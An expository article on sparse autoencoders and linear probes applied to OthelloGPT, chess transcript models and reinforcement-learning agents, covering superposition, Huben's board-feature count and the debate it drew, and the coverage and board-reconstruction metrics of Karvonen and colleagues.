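# Sparse dictionary methods applied to game-playing networks and reinforcement-learning agents

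## Game-playing networks, sparse dictionaries and probes

Sparse dictionary methods break a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, which seldom have a clear meaning individually. A sparse dictionary method approximates the activations on any given input by adding together a few units from a set larger than the list. Each unit, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations, together with a number for how strongly it is active. The features learned for one place in a network make up a dictionary, which is usually learned with a small second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). These methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer neural networks into components that people can understand.

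Researchers developed sparse dictionary methods mainly for language models, where dictionaries are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the features that a good dictionary of English text should contain. Games come much closer to providing such a list. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess moves because a program can compute the exact state of the board at every step. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to test dictionaries. It relies on board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts about a position that a program can compute, such as "my knight is on f3". The paper uses two scores. Coverage measures how well the single best feature detects each property, averaged over a list of properties. Board reconstruction measures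 how much of the whole board one can recover by combining every feature that detects some property with high precision.

### The games

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with black and white discs. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no legal move loses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. Since four squares are full at the start, a game lasts at most 60 moves. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves directly gives the occupied squares, but working out who owns them requires tracking the flips.

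In chess each side has sixteen pieces of six types (king, queen, rook, bishop, knight, pawn). Each type moves in its own way, and a piece captures by landing on an enemy piece's square. An attack on the king is a check, which the player must answer on the next move. If no answer exists, it is checkmate and the game ends. A pinned piece stands between an attacker and a more valuable piece, which would be exposed if the pinned piece moved. Each square is named by a letter and a number, from a1 to h8. The opening "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" means that White moves a pawn to e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight to f3. The notation usually gives a piece's destination but not its starting square, so a reader needs to know the board position to tell which knight moved.

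### Transcript models, engines and policies

A transcript model is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, trained only to predict the next move from lists of moves. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately.

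Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the best-known transcript model, OthelloGPT. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and 25.3 million parameters by the count in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can put a disc. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, without the rules, a picture of the board, or the information that B4 and C4 are neighbours. On unseen games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

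Memorising games cannot explain the model's low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games did much worse, at 5.17 per cent. The dictionary studies use the model trained on random games. The single-game models in *MetaOthello* (2026) still use the same design, with 8 layers, 512 dimensions and 20 million training games.

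*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) is the chess counterpart. Karvonen trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer model on 16 million human games from Lichess, a public chess site. Each token is a single character of chess notation, from a vocabulary of 32. The 8-layer model has the same shape as OthelloGPT, with 512 dimensions and about 25 million parameters. It makes a legal move 99.6 per cent of the time, and the 16-layer model does so 99.8 per cent of the time. Human players try to win, so the chess model learns some strategy along with the rules. The 8-layer model won 46 per cent of its games against the lowest level of Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program. That level is rated roughly 1300 Elo.

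An engine, by contrast, learns to play well. The engines relevant here follow AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is one of them. Such a network has a policy output, which rates the possible moves, and usually a value output, which estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses both to look ahead through possible continuations. Finding a representation of the board inside a model trained on game transcripts is a discovery, but an engine receives the position as input, so research on engines has concentrated on tactics, plans and concepts.

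Reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, also produces policies for mazes and small video games. These networks map an agent's observations to its actions, mostly without search. For example, *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that has to choose shapes and buckets, and learns a dictionary from the vectors the network uses to compute its decisions. The true state of such an environment may be as easy to compute as a chess position, but there is no established vocabulary, like pins and forks in chess, to compare the features with.

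### Superposition

A single neuron in an MLP layer, or a single one of the 512 numbers in a residual stream, usually does not stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. One likely cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

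Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

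Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, because reading one also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Networks reduce this interference with nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

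In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied a toy model with *n* features, of which *E* are active on average. They found that the width needed to give every feature a direction grows as *E* log(*n*/*E*), up to a constant. For 10,000 features with 50 active at a time, this expression is about 265, so a few hundred dimensions would be enough. Below this width, the network leaves out some features but still stores more features than it has dimensions.

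Chess roughly fits this picture. There are 64 × 12 = 768 facts of the form "this type of piece, in this colour, is on this square". Removing the 32 impossible ones (a pawn never stands on the first or last row) leaves 736, which is more than 512. At most 32 of these facts are true at once, because a board holds at most 32 pieces.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo superposition by re-describing each activation vector in a space with more dimensions, where most entries are zero. Let **x** be the activation vector at one place in the network. The encoder computes a list **f** of feature activations, usually several times longer than **x**:

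**f** = ReLU(E(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

The decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

**x̂** = D**f** + **b**

Here E and D are matrices, and **b** and **c** are vectors of constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at one, and the matching entry of **f** is that feature's strength. Training adjusts all four over a very large number of activation vectors so as to minimise

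‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The loss uses no labels. Its first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with total feature activity and so pushes most of **f** to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, a dictionary wider than **x** could copy its input without separating it into features. The columns of D have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of **f** and lengthening the columns, without making **f** any sparser.

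Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Karvonen and colleagues used 4,096 and 8,192 features on the 512-dimensional residual stream after the sixth layer of the Othello and chess transcript models.

A case small enough to do by hand shows why sparsity matters. Take two dimensions and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

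d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

If the constants are zero and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of **x** with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two.

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then **x** = d₁ and the scores are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU removes the negative scores and the decoder returns d₁ exactly, so three features fit into two dimensions without error when only one is active. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and the third scores −1. The SAE then gives both features a strength of 0.5, and its reconstruction is half as long as **x**. If feature 2 is active at only 0.4, the first two scores are 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU removes feature 2. If all three features are active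 at strength 1, their directions cancel and **x** is zero, so no method could recover them from **x**.

The outcome therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then about 1 per cent of the inputs that activate any of them activate two or more. If each is active on half of inputs, the figure is 57 per cent.

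The encoder causes the failure with two features. A slower procedure that searched over pairs of directions would find strengths 1 and 1, since no other pair with positive strengths gives the same **x**. Bricken and colleagues considered stronger methods of this sort but preferred the simple encoder because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access, since the network's own layers are about as simple as the encoder.

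The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which means it weakens the activations of features that should be active. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main fixes. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature activations on each input. A gated SAE determines which features are active separately from how strongly they activate. A JumpReLU SAE sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and directly penalises the number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues added p-annealing, a training schedule that gradually moves the penalty towards a count of active features.

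Two related tools replace individual layers of the network. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features, and low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces an attention layer with many simple heads, few of which are active at once. Researchers use both to trace circuits, meaning which features in one layer produce which features in the next.

Two numbers accompany almost every SAE. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Loss recovered is the share of the original network's predictive performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the true activations:

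(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the prediction error after the activations are replaced with zeros. If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 5.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.3, then loss recovered is (5.0 − 2.3)/(5.0 − 2.0), or 0.9. Zeros can badly damage a network, so almost any sensible reconstruction looks good by comparison. Loss recovered also doesn't measure whether a feature means anything.

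### Linear probes and the Othello board

A linear probe is a simpler tool. The researcher picks a property in advance, labels many inputs with it, and trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. For an Othello square with three possible states, the probe multiplies the activation vector by a 512×3 matrix and turns the three results into probabilities. The matrix's columns are directions in activation space, like a dictionary's features. A probe can find only what its labels describe, whereas an SAE finds directions without labels, and the researcher must then work out what they mean.

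Accuracy is a poor measure for both sparse dictionaries and probes, because most board state properties are false most of the time. If "my knight is on f3" holds in 100 of 1,000 positions, a detector that never fires is 90 per cent accurate. Precision is the share of a detector's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. A feature that fires on 50 of the 100 knight positions and nowhere else has precision 1, recall 0.5 and F1 of about 0.67, while the detector that never fires has an F1 of zero.

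Li and colleagues used probes to test whether OthelloGPT represents the board. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The error of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent at any layer, compared with about 27 per cent for the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer reached an error of 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a linear form. They also changed activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square was a different colour, and the network then predicted the legal moves of the altered board.

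Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares for the same network as "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of by colour. This raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent. The rules of Othello treat the two colours alike, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. If the network stores ownership, it represents a black disc as "mine" when Black is to move and as "yours" one move later, so no single direction represents "black". A probe for colour would have to reverse its reading every turn, which a nonlinear probe can do but a weighted sum cannot.

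Accurate decoding does not prove that the network uses what the probe reads. To test this, Nanda and colleagues steered the network by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer, then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without steering, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Steering a disc to the other owner cut that to 0.10, and erasing a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. A linear probe could also read which discs the latest move had flipped, with F1 scores up to 0.97. But the network does not choose moves from its representation of the board alone. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often show up in an earlier layer than the fully correct board, and Nanda and colleagues suspected that simpler circuits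 take over as the board fills.

The result has held up in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which reports nearly identical accuracies with the new labels and a linear probe that succeeds even on a one-layer Othello model. However, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw probe score means little without a floor, the score that simple inputs alone would allow, and revisits four well-known probing studies on that basis, including one on the Othello board. Always answering "empty" is right for about 53 per cent of squares, and whether a square is occupied follows directly from the list of moves, so part of any probe's score is not evidence that the network tracks the board. The jump from 75 to over 99 per cent on the same activations is harder to explain this way.

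Karvonen found a similar result in chess, a harder game. Linear probes, trained separately for White's and Black's moves, classified each square into one of 13 states (twelve pieces or blank). They reached 99.1 per cent accuracy on the 8-layer model, against 75.0 per cent on an untrained copy. Karvonen then subtracted from the residual stream the direction for a piece that the model was about to move. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 41.0 to 90.4 per cent. In the example that Karvonen plotted, however, deleting the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns harder to read.

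## Whether each fact about the board should have its own feature

A linear probe can find a direction for "mine", "yours" and "empty" at each Othello square because a researcher supplies the labels. One test of a sparse dictionary is whether it finds the same directions without labels. Robert Huben (Robert_AIZI on the forum LessWrong) ran this test in early 2024 and reported the result in *Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*. Much of the discussion under the report was about whether the autoencoder was at fault or whether it was wrong to expect it to find these features.

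### Huben's count

Huben trained his own OthelloGPT with the same shape as the original, but on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. About 5 per cent of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01 per cent for the original. Linear probes he trained on the residual stream after layer 6 misclassified 10 per cent of squares.

Huben compared probes with features by scoring both on AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a fact such as "F3 is empty", this is the chance that a random position where the fact holds gets a higher score than a random position where it does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Each of the 64 squares can be in one of three states, which gives 192 facts. The probes scored above 0.9 on all of them except the 12 about the four central squares, which are full from the start. Huben therefore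 took 0.9 as a semi-arbitrary threshold for a good detector, and 180 as the number of facts a dictionary could be expected to find.

Huben's dictionary had 1,024 features, of which about 122 were active at a time, and it left 17 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Nine features passed the threshold. They detected 9 of the 60 facts about whether a square is empty and none of the 120 about who owns it. Emptiness is easier to detect because the list of moves gives it directly. The best detector of ownership scored 0.86, on a corner square, where a disc can never flip. The best score away from the corners was 0.828. Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds. The autoencoders kept finding the squares around the centre and the corners, and detectors of ownership passed 0.9 only at corners.

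Commenters suggested trying earlier layers and giving the autoencoder separate encoder and decoder matrices. Huben had tied the two, so each feature was read and written along the same direction. With tied weights, layer 3 yielded up to 30 good detectors, but only one of them was for a square in the ring between the edge of the board and the squares around the centre. Untying the weights added a few more, mainly in layers 2 to 4, and Huben raised his count to 33 of 180 facts. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of layer. A later summary reports 33 of 192, which combines the revised count with all the facts, including the 12 that Huben had set aside because his own probes missed them.

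### From a missing feature to a failed dictionary

Huben did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but the conclusion that the autoencoder fell short depends on something like this:

1. OthelloGPT represents the state of every square.
2. It gives each state of each square its own direction.
3. A good dictionary has a separate feature for each such direction.
4. So a dictionary that lacks a feature for one of these states has failed.

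The claim that the network represents the board has the most support, mainly from probing and steering experiments by Nanda and colleagues on the original OthelloGPT. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the probes and reported near-perfect steering with simple edits, after which the model predicted only legal moves for the edited position.

These results concern the original network, and Huben's copy was much weaker. One commenter cited the quality of the copy as a main concern. Huben agreed that clearer features should be easier for an autoencoder to find, and planned to repeat the work on the original model. But he replied that his copy was good enough for probes to find the board, so it was worth knowing if an autoencoder could not match them. He also asked whether large language models would be trained well enough if autoencoders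 work only on sufficiently trained networks.

Another group in the discussion had already trained autoencoders on the original model at layer 6, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. They reported extremely similar results but had not written them up. These results make the weak model an unlikely explanation for the low count at that layer, but they are weaker evidence against a problem with Huben's training method. A commenter thought his autoencoder was substantially undertrained and suggested 10 or 100 times more data. Huben also had not measured loss recovered, so it is unclear how much using the dictionary's reconstructions would reduce OthelloGPT's predictive performance.

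### Does each fact have its own direction?

In a comment, interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom objected that a linear probe can read a fact even if the network has no separate feature for it. Suppose the network stores "A and B are both mine" along one direction and "A is mine but B is not" along another. A probe that adds the two readings detects "A is mine" without error, although the network never stored that fact separately. Steering, or editing the activations along the probe's direction, is stronger evidence than reading because later layers respond as they would to a changed disc. But this edit would change both stored combinations, and a later layer that sums them might respond in the same way.

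The differences between layers give some support to Bloom's objection. A commenter who was training dictionaries of 512 to 1,024 features on the original model found more single-square features in the middle layers than in the later ones, where features more often represented a few neighbouring squares in particular states. This fits the model's task, since only the legality of each move matters by the last layer. Huben's counts were also lower at layer 6 (9) than at layer 3 (up to 30), even though another commenter noted that the probes become more accurate with depth. The L1 penalty has the same form at every layer, so at least part of the drop probably comes from how the network arranges the information.

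*Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, an earlier student project from a 2023 deep-learning course at MIT, also found features related to upcoming moves at layer 4 of the original OthelloGPT. The students first guessed that some features would respond to the position of the latest move, but most of the features they examined responded to moves all over the board. When they looked at the next move instead, they found that roughly a hundred or more features were active mainly when it fell in one to three small regions. The clearest case was feature 15 in a dictionary of 4,096. When its activation exceeded 0.001, the next move was in one cluster near the bottom of the board 90 per cent of the time.

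The students suggested that the network had become confident about the next move early on. That is hard to reconcile with training on random games, in which each move is picked arbitrarily from the legal ones. If the test games were also random, a rate of 90 per cent means that almost all the legal moves in those positions were in that cluster. The feature could be tracking where legal moves remain, or simply which part of the board is still empty. Huben found the same ambiguity when he looked for features that signal legal moves. Several that seemed to do so turned out to detect empty squares, which are often legal to play on.

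### Why a sparse dictionary can merge two facts

Even if the network gives every fact its own direction, an autoencoder's training objective can favour a dictionary without the matching features. Bloom also made this point, saying that the L1 penalty should push an autoencoder towards features for "A and B" and "A and not B" instead of a feature for "A".

A penalty on total feature strength can favor a feature that combines two facts. Suppose the network stores "A is mine" and "B is mine" along perpendicular unit vectors **a** and **b**, so the activation is **a** + **b** when both facts hold. A dictionary with one feature for each fact reconstructs this activation with two features at strength 1, for a total of 2. If a third feature along (**a** + **b**)/√2 is added, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the dictionary with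 the combined feature has the lower loss.

A one-layer encoder can do this. It computes the first feature's score as **a**·**x** − **b**·**x**, which is 1 when only A is mine and 0 when both are, and the second's as **b**·**x** − **a**·**x**. The combined feature's score is √2(**a**·**x** + **b**·**x** − 1), which is positive only when both facts hold. The feature along **a** is therefore active only when A is mine and B is not. No feature in the dictionary detects "A is mine" in general, although the network has a direction for it.

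Merging facts into one feature reduces the sparsity penalty more as the number of facts grows. Five facts that hold together add 5 to the penalty as separate features, but √5, about 2.24, as one. Othello produces long lines of one colour because a move flips every disc it encloses, and a participant in the discussion suggested that the autoencoder was exploiting these lines. If so, changing the training method might not help much, but training on different games might. One feature that Huben examined by hand fits this account. It was strongly active when F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly active when E2 to E6 were. He found it among features that closely matched a probe direction but classified single squares badly.

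*A is for Absorption* reports a related failure in autoencoders trained on language models. Even when the true features are linear and sparse, an autoencoder does not recover them if they form a hierarchy, in which one feature is active only when another is. Othello has such hierarchies. "F3 is mine" implies "F3 is occupied", and a line of five white discs implies that each of the five squares is white.

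The Othello board also fits poorly with the assumption that few features are active at once. Every square is always in one of the three states, so 64 of the 192 facts are true in any position. In chess, a much smaller share of the piece facts are true at once. A dictionary with one feature per Othello fact would need 64 active features before it represented anything else, which is why Huben had accepted 122 active features when Bloom suggested that this might be too many. The network also has 512 dimensions, so it has room to store all 192 facts at right angles, without superposition.

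The MIT students instead attributed the difficulty to Othello requiring reasoning across layers that does not split into separate features. They compared their autoencoders with published ones for Pythia-70m, a small language model. With 8,192 features, the mean squared error at layer 4 was 0.744 for OthelloGPT and 0.148 for Pythia. With 32,768 features and a penalty three times as large, the errors were 2.601 and 0.222. But this error depends on the size of the activations, so doubling every activation multiplies it by four. The students did not correct for the scale of the two networks' activations, so their comparison cannot show that Othello is harder.

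The merging argument does not fully explain Huben's result either. In the example, the autoencoder has to read the first feature along one direction and write it along another, which Huben's first autoencoder could not do because its weights were tied. Untying them made this kind of merging easier, yet the number of single-square features rose slightly. The dictionary was also too small to have a separate feature for every pair of squares, since sixty squares form 1,770 pairs and it had only 1,024 features.

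### A feature for two squares

Suppose a feature is active exactly when squares A and B are both "mine", and B is mine in half of the positions where A is. Whenever the feature is active, A is mine. But the feature is inactive in half of the positions where A is mine, so its AUROC as a detector of "A is mine" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It would pass Huben's threshold of 0.9 only if B were mine in more than 80 per cent of the positions where A is.

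Suppose the dictionary also has a feature for "A is mine and B is not". It scores 0.75 as well, so Huben's count would record nothing for A. Yet the two features together detect the fact perfectly, because one of them is active whenever A is mine and neither is active otherwise.

The two-square feature is therefore good evidence that the layer contains information about both squares, but much weaker evidence that the network itself computes "A and B", because the dictionary could have built the feature from two separate directions. To test this, a researcher could average the activations separately over positions where neither square is mine, only A is, only B is, and both are. Because other squares vary along with these two, the positions should match on the rest of the board as far as possible. If the network stores the two facts separately, the change from "neither" to "both" should equal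 the sum of the changes for A alone and B alone. Any remainder belongs to the combination, and the researcher could remove it to see whether the predicted moves change. Neither Huben nor the MIT students tested this, and the students listed interventions on features as future work.

A network probably computes some combinations of facts about the board, since the legality of a move depends on several squares at once. A dictionary with features only for single squares might miss this part of the computation. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) treats the ability to reveal compositional features as an advantage of autoencoders over probes.

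### What Huben's result supports

Bloom thought the report overclaimed, because nobody understood OthelloGPT well enough to say that the autoencoder had failed rather than returned something unexpected. As Bloom put it, "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the set of concepts used to describe the network's activity. Huben replied that this was part of what interested him. A network might have one set of concepts that people understand and another that is alien to them, and an autoencoder might find many interpretable features while missing the human set. He wanted a single example to show that this was possible. After Bloom's criticism, he reworded the bolded claims in his abstract.

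A dictionary may have no feature for a particular fact about the board, even when a probe reads that fact easily, so someone who wants to monitor the fact cannot assume that a feature for it exists. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that the dictionary failed, because a low count of features that match single facts does not show that the information is missing from the dictionary. Bloom predicted that combinations of features would classify the board well, and Huben agreed that someone should test this. When Karvonen and colleagues later combined features on the original OthelloGPT, their best board reconstruction score was 0.95, close to the 0.99 of linear probes, although the best coverage by single features was only 0.52.

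## Scoring dictionaries against the board: coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game and compared them on two scores. Coverage measures how well individual features match individual facts about the board, much as Huben's count did. Board reconstruction measures how well the features together determine the position.

### The properties

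Each basic board state property is the presence of a given type of piece on a given square. Chess has 768 of these properties, and Othello, which has only two kinds of disc, has 128. Neither count includes empty squares.

Chess also has a list of strategic properties, which Karvonen and colleagues chose from their own knowledge of the game and from an earlier probing study of AlphaZero. Othello has no such list because its model learned from random legal moves. Twelve of the strategic properties describe the position as a whole:

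- The player to move is in check, could give check, or could capture the enemy queen.
- The player still has a queen, or still has both bishops.
- The player may still castle (a joint move of king and rook, which both must not have moved before), with separate properties for each side of the board.
- The player has a fork, in which one piece attacks several of the opponent's major pieces, or has a piece pinned to the king.
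- The player can capture en passant, a special capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside the player's own pawn.
- Two pieces of the same type could move to the same square, so the notation would need an extra character.

Another 64 properties indicate which squares the opponent threatens, and 64 more indicate which squares the player can legally move to, so the strategic list has 140 entries.

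### Coverage

A feature has a strength, whereas a property is either true or false. To compare them, Karvonen and colleagues turned each feature into a yes-or-no detector by choosing a threshold *t* between 0 and 1:

φᵢ,ₜ(**x**) = 1 if fᵢ(**x**) > *t* × (largest recorded value of fᵢ), and 0 otherwise.

If a feature's largest recorded strength is 10 and *t* is 0.2, the detector outputs yes whenever the strength is above 2. The values of *t* run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best one is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

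For each property *g* in a set *G*, coverage takes the F1 score of the detector that matches *g* best, then averages over the set:

Coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ_g max_t max_i F1(φᵢ,ₜ ; *g*)

A coverage of 1 means that every property has a feature that detects it perfectly, but nobody knows what a perfect dictionary would score. Karvonen notes in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the work, that a dictionary could faithfully describe the network's activity and still score well below 1 if the network does not store the board one square at a time.

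As printed, the formula uses the best threshold for each property separately, but the accompanying text describes trying each threshold on the whole dictionary and keeping the best overall score. These can give different results. Suppose two properties have F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.5 at one threshold, and 0.6 and 0.8 at another. Separate thresholds give a coverage of 0.85, while a single threshold gives 0.70. Cao and colleagues, who reused the metrics on OthelloGPT in 2026, wrote the formula with a single threshold for the whole dictionary.

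### Board reconstruction

Board reconstruction relies on features with high precision and does not require each one to have high recall. Part of the motivation, given in Karvonen's post, is that chess experts are very good at remembering realistic positions but not random arrangements of pieces, which suggests that they store familiar patterns instead of single squares. A network might do the same, and a feature for such a pattern would have high precision but low recall for each of its pieces.

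The post illustrates this with feature 172 from a chess dictionary. When the feature is active, there is a 98 per cent chance that a white knight is on f3 and a 79 per cent chance that a black bishop is on g4. The figure for the bishop also rises to 98 per cent when the activation is above half of its maximum. The feature gives little information about where the black pawns are. It is therefore a high-precision detector of the knight and the bishop, although white knights also stand on f3 in many positions with no bishop on g4.

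The score uses two sets of 1,000 games. Karvonen and colleagues use the first set to list the properties that each feature detects with a precision of at least 0.95, a cut-off that the post calls arbitrary. On the second set, they predict that a property is true if any feature found to detect it is active, and false otherwise.

To see the effect of pooling, suppose "my knight is on f3" is true in 40 of 100 positions. Feature X is active in 20 of them and feature Y in another 18, and neither is active when the knight is elsewhere. X has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, and Y's is 0.62. Coverage uses only the better score, so this property gets 0.67. Pooling the two features identifies 38 of the 40 positions with no false positives, which raises recall to 0.95 and F1 to 0.97.

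The board reconstruction score is calculated for each position rather than for each board property. An F1 score compares all the predicted pieces with the pieces actually on the board, and the final score is the average over all positions in the test games. If a position has 10 pieces to find and the features predict 9, of which 8 are correct, the precision is 0.89, the recall is 0.8 and the F1 is 0.84. A position where no high-precision feature is active scores zero.

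Pooling also adds up mistakes. If ten features are each active in 20 positions and right in 19, all ten pass the 0.95 rule. But if they are right in the same 19 positions and wrong in ten different ones, the pooled prediction is right 19 times and wrong 10 times, for a precision of 0.66. Checking the predictions on separate games exposes such errors, so it is hard to get a high reconstruction score by pooling many loosely related features.

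But the 0.95 rule does not establish why a feature goes with a fact. One reader of the post asked whether feature 172 might be related to a chess opening. A feature that detected an opening would count as a detector of every piece the opening reliably puts on a certain square, even if the network did not track those pieces individually. One could test this with games that reach the same arrangement of pieces by a different order of moves.

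Karvonen and colleagues removed the simplest shortcut of this kind by leaving pieces on their starting squares out of both chess scores. Early in a game, the position in the transcript is enough to guess where most of these pieces are. A dictionary trained after the first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board, scores 0.01 on reconstruction under this rule and 0.52 without it. The rule lowers the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

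### Trained and untrained networks

The main comparison is between the best dictionaries and two baselines, linear probes and dictionaries for a network of the same design with random weights. The scores are for the piece-on-square properties.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
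| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each figure is the best that any dictionary reached, so the coverage and reconstruction figures in a row may come from different dictionaries. The random baseline's best score probably comes from a smaller set of dictionaries. Karvonen's notes for the released chess dictionaries (*chess_saes*) name only a file of standard SAEs for the random network, whereas the trained network's best score is the best of four training methods. This is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.01 and 0.85. An appendix to the paper gives lower scores for the same chess properties, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference.

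The random network matters because an SAE can find structure even in the activations of an untrained network, which depend on the moves in the transcript and its length. If dictionaries for a random network scored almost as well as those for a trained one, the scores would mostly reflect the transcript. For piece positions, dictionaries for the trained network score much higher.

The shortfall against the probes is harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues take it as a sign that SAEs do not capture everything the network represents about the board. That is plausible for chess, where reconstruction scores 0.13 below the probe. But the probes are trained on the correct answers and have a weight for every dimension, while the reconstruction rule only checks whether some listed feature is active. A better way of combining the same features might recover more of the board.

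### Check, forks and pins

The random baseline matters for the strategic properties, because the random network does almost as well as the trained one on some of them. The table gives the linear probe's F1 and the two dictionary scores, with the random network's score after the slash.

| Property | Linear probe | Coverage, trained / random | Reconstruction, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
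| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.06 | 0.92 / 0.00 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.00 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.00 |

Queens tend to leave the board as a game goes on, so the length of the transcript is a good predictor of whether a player still has one. The score of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence of what the trained network has learned. Coverage for "could give check" has a similar problem. A detector that always outputs yes has perfect recall, so it gets an F1 of 0.52 on a property that is true in 35 per cent of positions.

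Detecting en passant is the most impressive result. The right to capture en passant lasts for one move and arises only when two pawns are in a particular arrangement. The random network's dictionaries did not detect it at all. In a game shown in Karvonen's post, the en passant detector is active at only two points, and the player to move could capture en passant at both.

The scores for pins are low, although one of the paper's most striking examples is a pin detector. That feature is active after a player blocks a diagonal check with a piece, which pins the piece, anywhere on the board. Its precision is above 0.95, but it detects only one way for a pin to arise, so it misses most pins. The paper also shows a feature that is active when a rook attacks a queen, regardless of where the two pieces stand. The closest property on the list is whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen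 with any piece, so a sensible feature for rook threats would get only partial credit.

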